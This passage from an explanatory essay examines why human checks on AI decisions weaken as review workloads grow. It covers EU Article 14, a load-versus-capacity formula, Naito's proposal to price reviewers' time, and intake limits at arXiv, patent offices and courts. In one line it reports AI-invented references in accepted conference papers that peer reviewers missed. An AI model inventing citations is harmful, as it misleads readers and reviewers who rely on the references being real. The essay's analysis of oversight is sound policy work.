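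The best evidence for this criticism comes from cases where people already had to check, such as Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command, and the disputed 1.2-second reviews at Cigna. Naito also cites a study of papers that two leading computing conferences accepted in 2025. About one in twenty contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented, and peer reviewers had missed them.

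More accurate AI could make the problem worse. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and in a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, keeping supervisors alert costs more as AI becomes more accurate. Fewer errors would still get through if the AI improved faster than its supervisors' attention declined, so these findings are a stronger argument against relying on supervisors than against using accurate AI.

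Defenders of Article 14 can reply that a one-second check might break the law, since the person would have neither the time nor the support to oversee anything. Large companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. European courts have also been willing to treat a decision as automated when the human's role is mostly nominal. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders relied on the score heavily, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan.

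This reply is reasonable but depends on someone finding out how thorough the checks were. Regulators could ask for the median time per decision and how often reviewers overrule the AI, but a low rate of overruling might just mean that the AI is good. A better test is to plant known errors in the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Naito recommends regular audits of this kind, and Green wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system. With such evidence, a regulator could enforce Article 14 without setting a minimum review time.

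Article 14 also doesn't specify where the reviewers will come from. An organisation that can't find enough of them has to accept fewer cases or let people wait.

### Load that grows faster than staff

Naito proposes limits on how much work enters review in the first place. The proposal is for fields such as patents, lawsuits and peer review, where anyone can submit, mistakes can do serious harm, no machine can establish whether the work is correct, and a person or organisation remains accountable. The load on reviewers is

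load = number of submissions × review time per submission

If submissions grow 18% a year and each takes 10% longer to review, load grows by about 30% a year. Suppose reviewers start with s times as much time as they need, and hiring adds a fixed fraction a of the original capacity each year. Load growing at a rate g then overtakes capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

The left side eventually exceeds the right, however large s and a are, because it grows exponentially while the right side grows linearly. With 30% annual growth and no other hiring, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently eliminating 95% of the load would postpone it by 11.4 years.

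Naito concludes that slowing load growth works better than adding reviewers, but which works better depends on how busy the reviewers already are. The table below applies the formula to load growing 30% a year, with no hiring except in the third column.

| Share of reviewers' time in use now | Years to overload with no action | With twice as many reviewers | With growth cut to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
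| 80% | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

An office already close to its limit gains more from hiring, while slower growth helps more when reviewers still have plenty of spare time. That is also when a limit on submissions is hardest to justify to the people it affects.

The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. This may be realistic for several years if demand is elastic, but if demand saturates, a single round of hiring could be enough. Capacity doesn't have to grow linearly. The ICLR conference recruited reviewers from among its authors, so the number of reviews kept pace with the number of papers.

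### Putting a price on reviewers' time

Naito's design has three parts. First, software estimates how much work a submission will cause by counting features such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the median for past submissions in the field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. A patent application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8. An office can also give some features more weight than others. Second, the office limits the total hours its reviewers work on submissions each week, so they don't have to rush. Third, anyone who submits unusually heavy work, or more than a set number of items, must pay an extra cost for each one.

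Applicants would spend time instead of paying a fee, because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other applicants. In Naito's illustration, the applicant shows identification at an office, waits perhaps two hours, or longer for heavier submissions, and receives a code that admits one submission. Someone who used AI to write 100,000 applications would need 100,000 waits. Naito uses this procedure only to show that a design can limit volume without anyone judging content, and doesn't recommend it as it stands. The wait wouldn't deter valuable submissions. If an application is worth $10,000 and hiring someone to wait costs $30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 330 hours to outweigh the application's value.

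Naito compared this design with simply strengthening review in 100,000 simulated scenarios. The median time before load exceeded capacity rose from five years to eight, and the median gain was three years.

No office has tried the design, so none of the simulation's main inputs was measured in an office using it. Naito assumes that scoring submissions initially removes 50 to 95% of the load and that this effect takes 5 to 50 years to wear off. If applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, the design beats strengthening review in fewer than half of the scenarios. They may learn sooner, because AI tools can already rewrite a document to fit a page limit. Naito also assumes, without direct evidence, that the review time each submission needs will grow by 10 to 40% a year. If it doesn't grow, a limit on the number of submissions is enough by itself.

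The design also leaves many people waiting. By the tenth year of the median scenario, reviewers have no capacity for half of all demand, compared with 82% if the office only strengthens review. The three years are therefore best seen as time to find another solution.

### What happened at arXiv

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried several limits on intake. Its volunteer moderators check that papers meet basic scholarly standards. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Average annual growth rose from about 10% over the first eight years to about 40% over the last two. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

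In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would accept computer science review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. It had been receiving hundreds of review articles, according to 404 Media. The rule saves moderators' time but passes the work to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also busy.

arXiv added three more rules in 2026 (Gault, 2026). From January, new authors needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough. In May, arXiv said it would ban people for a year if they submitted careless AI-written work. In October, it limited each person to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once.

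The ban resembles liability because it discourages carelessness by penalizing it. It applies only where there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors left AI output unchecked, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). This standard protects innocent authors, but someone still has to find the evidence. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) raises doubts about whether staff can do this on a large scale.

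The monthly limit requires no judgement about content. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. This is a good argument for limiting how many papers each person can submit.

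So far the limit hasn't stopped submissions from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the new rule, which is a daily average about 1% higher than September's. One month is too short to judge the rule, and submissions might have grown faster without it. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the academic blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Naito's simulation assumes that a limit per person stops the total from more than doubling, but in practice the total can keep growing if more people submit.

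SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, restricted submissions by subject instead. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months, to relieve its moderators and give it time to write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026). A pause like this is easy to apply, but it also turns away careful work.

Some open-source software projects have restricted who can contribute, as Pi did by closing pull requests from strangers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, instead reduced the incentive for careless submissions by ending payments for reports of security flaws in early 2026. They had received many poor AI-written reports, but the change also ended payments to people who find real flaws.

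### Patents

Filing volume can jump suddenly, as it did in Japan. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) lists 30,507 patent applications in November 2025 and 82,188 in December. The December surge accounts for essentially all of that year's 17% rise in applications. According to Naito, the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but the office's figures don't give a cause. A few very large filers could have caused the jump, and a single month isn't good evidence of steady growth.

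It also didn't immediately overwhelm the examiners. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office publishes its yearly status report for 2026* reports no major change in the time to a first decision. Applicants in Japan have three years to request an examination, which costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim. Some will probably decide that their application isn't worth the fee. Japan thus already charges for examiners' time while letting people file cheaply and keep their priority over later applicants.

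Fees can also change what applicants write. After the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for additional claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the protection about as broad, according to research that Naito cites. American applicants pay for extra claims but effectively not for extra length, and their patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades. Applicants can also challenge strict limits in court. In 2007 the American patent office adopted a rule that generally limited applications to 25 claims, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after applicants sued.

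### Courts and the cost to access

Limits on how many lawsuits someone can file are much harder to justify, because access to a court is a right. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel expects cheap AI help to produce a boom in litigation, and cites estimates that each year Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved while state courts handle about 100 million cases. If AI brought even a tenth of those problems to court, the courts would have about 12% more cases. Many would be valid claims from people who couldn't afford a lawyer, though cheap filing would also help people who sue to harass someone.

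Arbel argues that overloaded courts have historically adjusted "legal thermostats". They might, for example, demand stronger evidence or dismiss more claims as too minor. People could then find it easier to file a case but harder to win one. The Second Circuit seems to have done something similar when immigration appeals rose sharply. Such changes are less visible than a limit on filings. Arbel would rather have courts use AI to process more cases, which could preserve access but would give judges AI work of their own to check.

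Courts openly restrict some filings. Appeal briefs have length limits, and in California a litigant whom a court has declared vexatious needs a judge's permission to file a new case without a lawyer. These rules target long documents and proven abuse, so they harm access to the courts less than a limit on everyone's filings would.

Intake limits always burden some people more than others. A researcher without contacts may struggle to find an endorser, and in-person waiting would be hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office, while rich applicants could hire others to wait. Overload is also unfair. Naito warns that hurried reviewers may rely on an applicant's reputation or employer, and that the public bears the harm from errors they miss. A limit seems reasonable for preprints, since authors can usually post a paper a month later or on their own website. It would be much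 less reasonable for someone appealing an eviction, who could lose their home because of a month's delay.

Limits on outside submissions also don't help when an organisation creates its own cases, as welfare agencies and insurers do. The law would have to limit the organisation itself, for example by allowing an agency to send only as many debt notices as its officers can properly review. At the rate before Robodebt, officers would have needed 43 years to get through the scheme's first batch of cases. Under such a limit, the government would have had to hire many more officers or leave most of the suspected overpayments alone.
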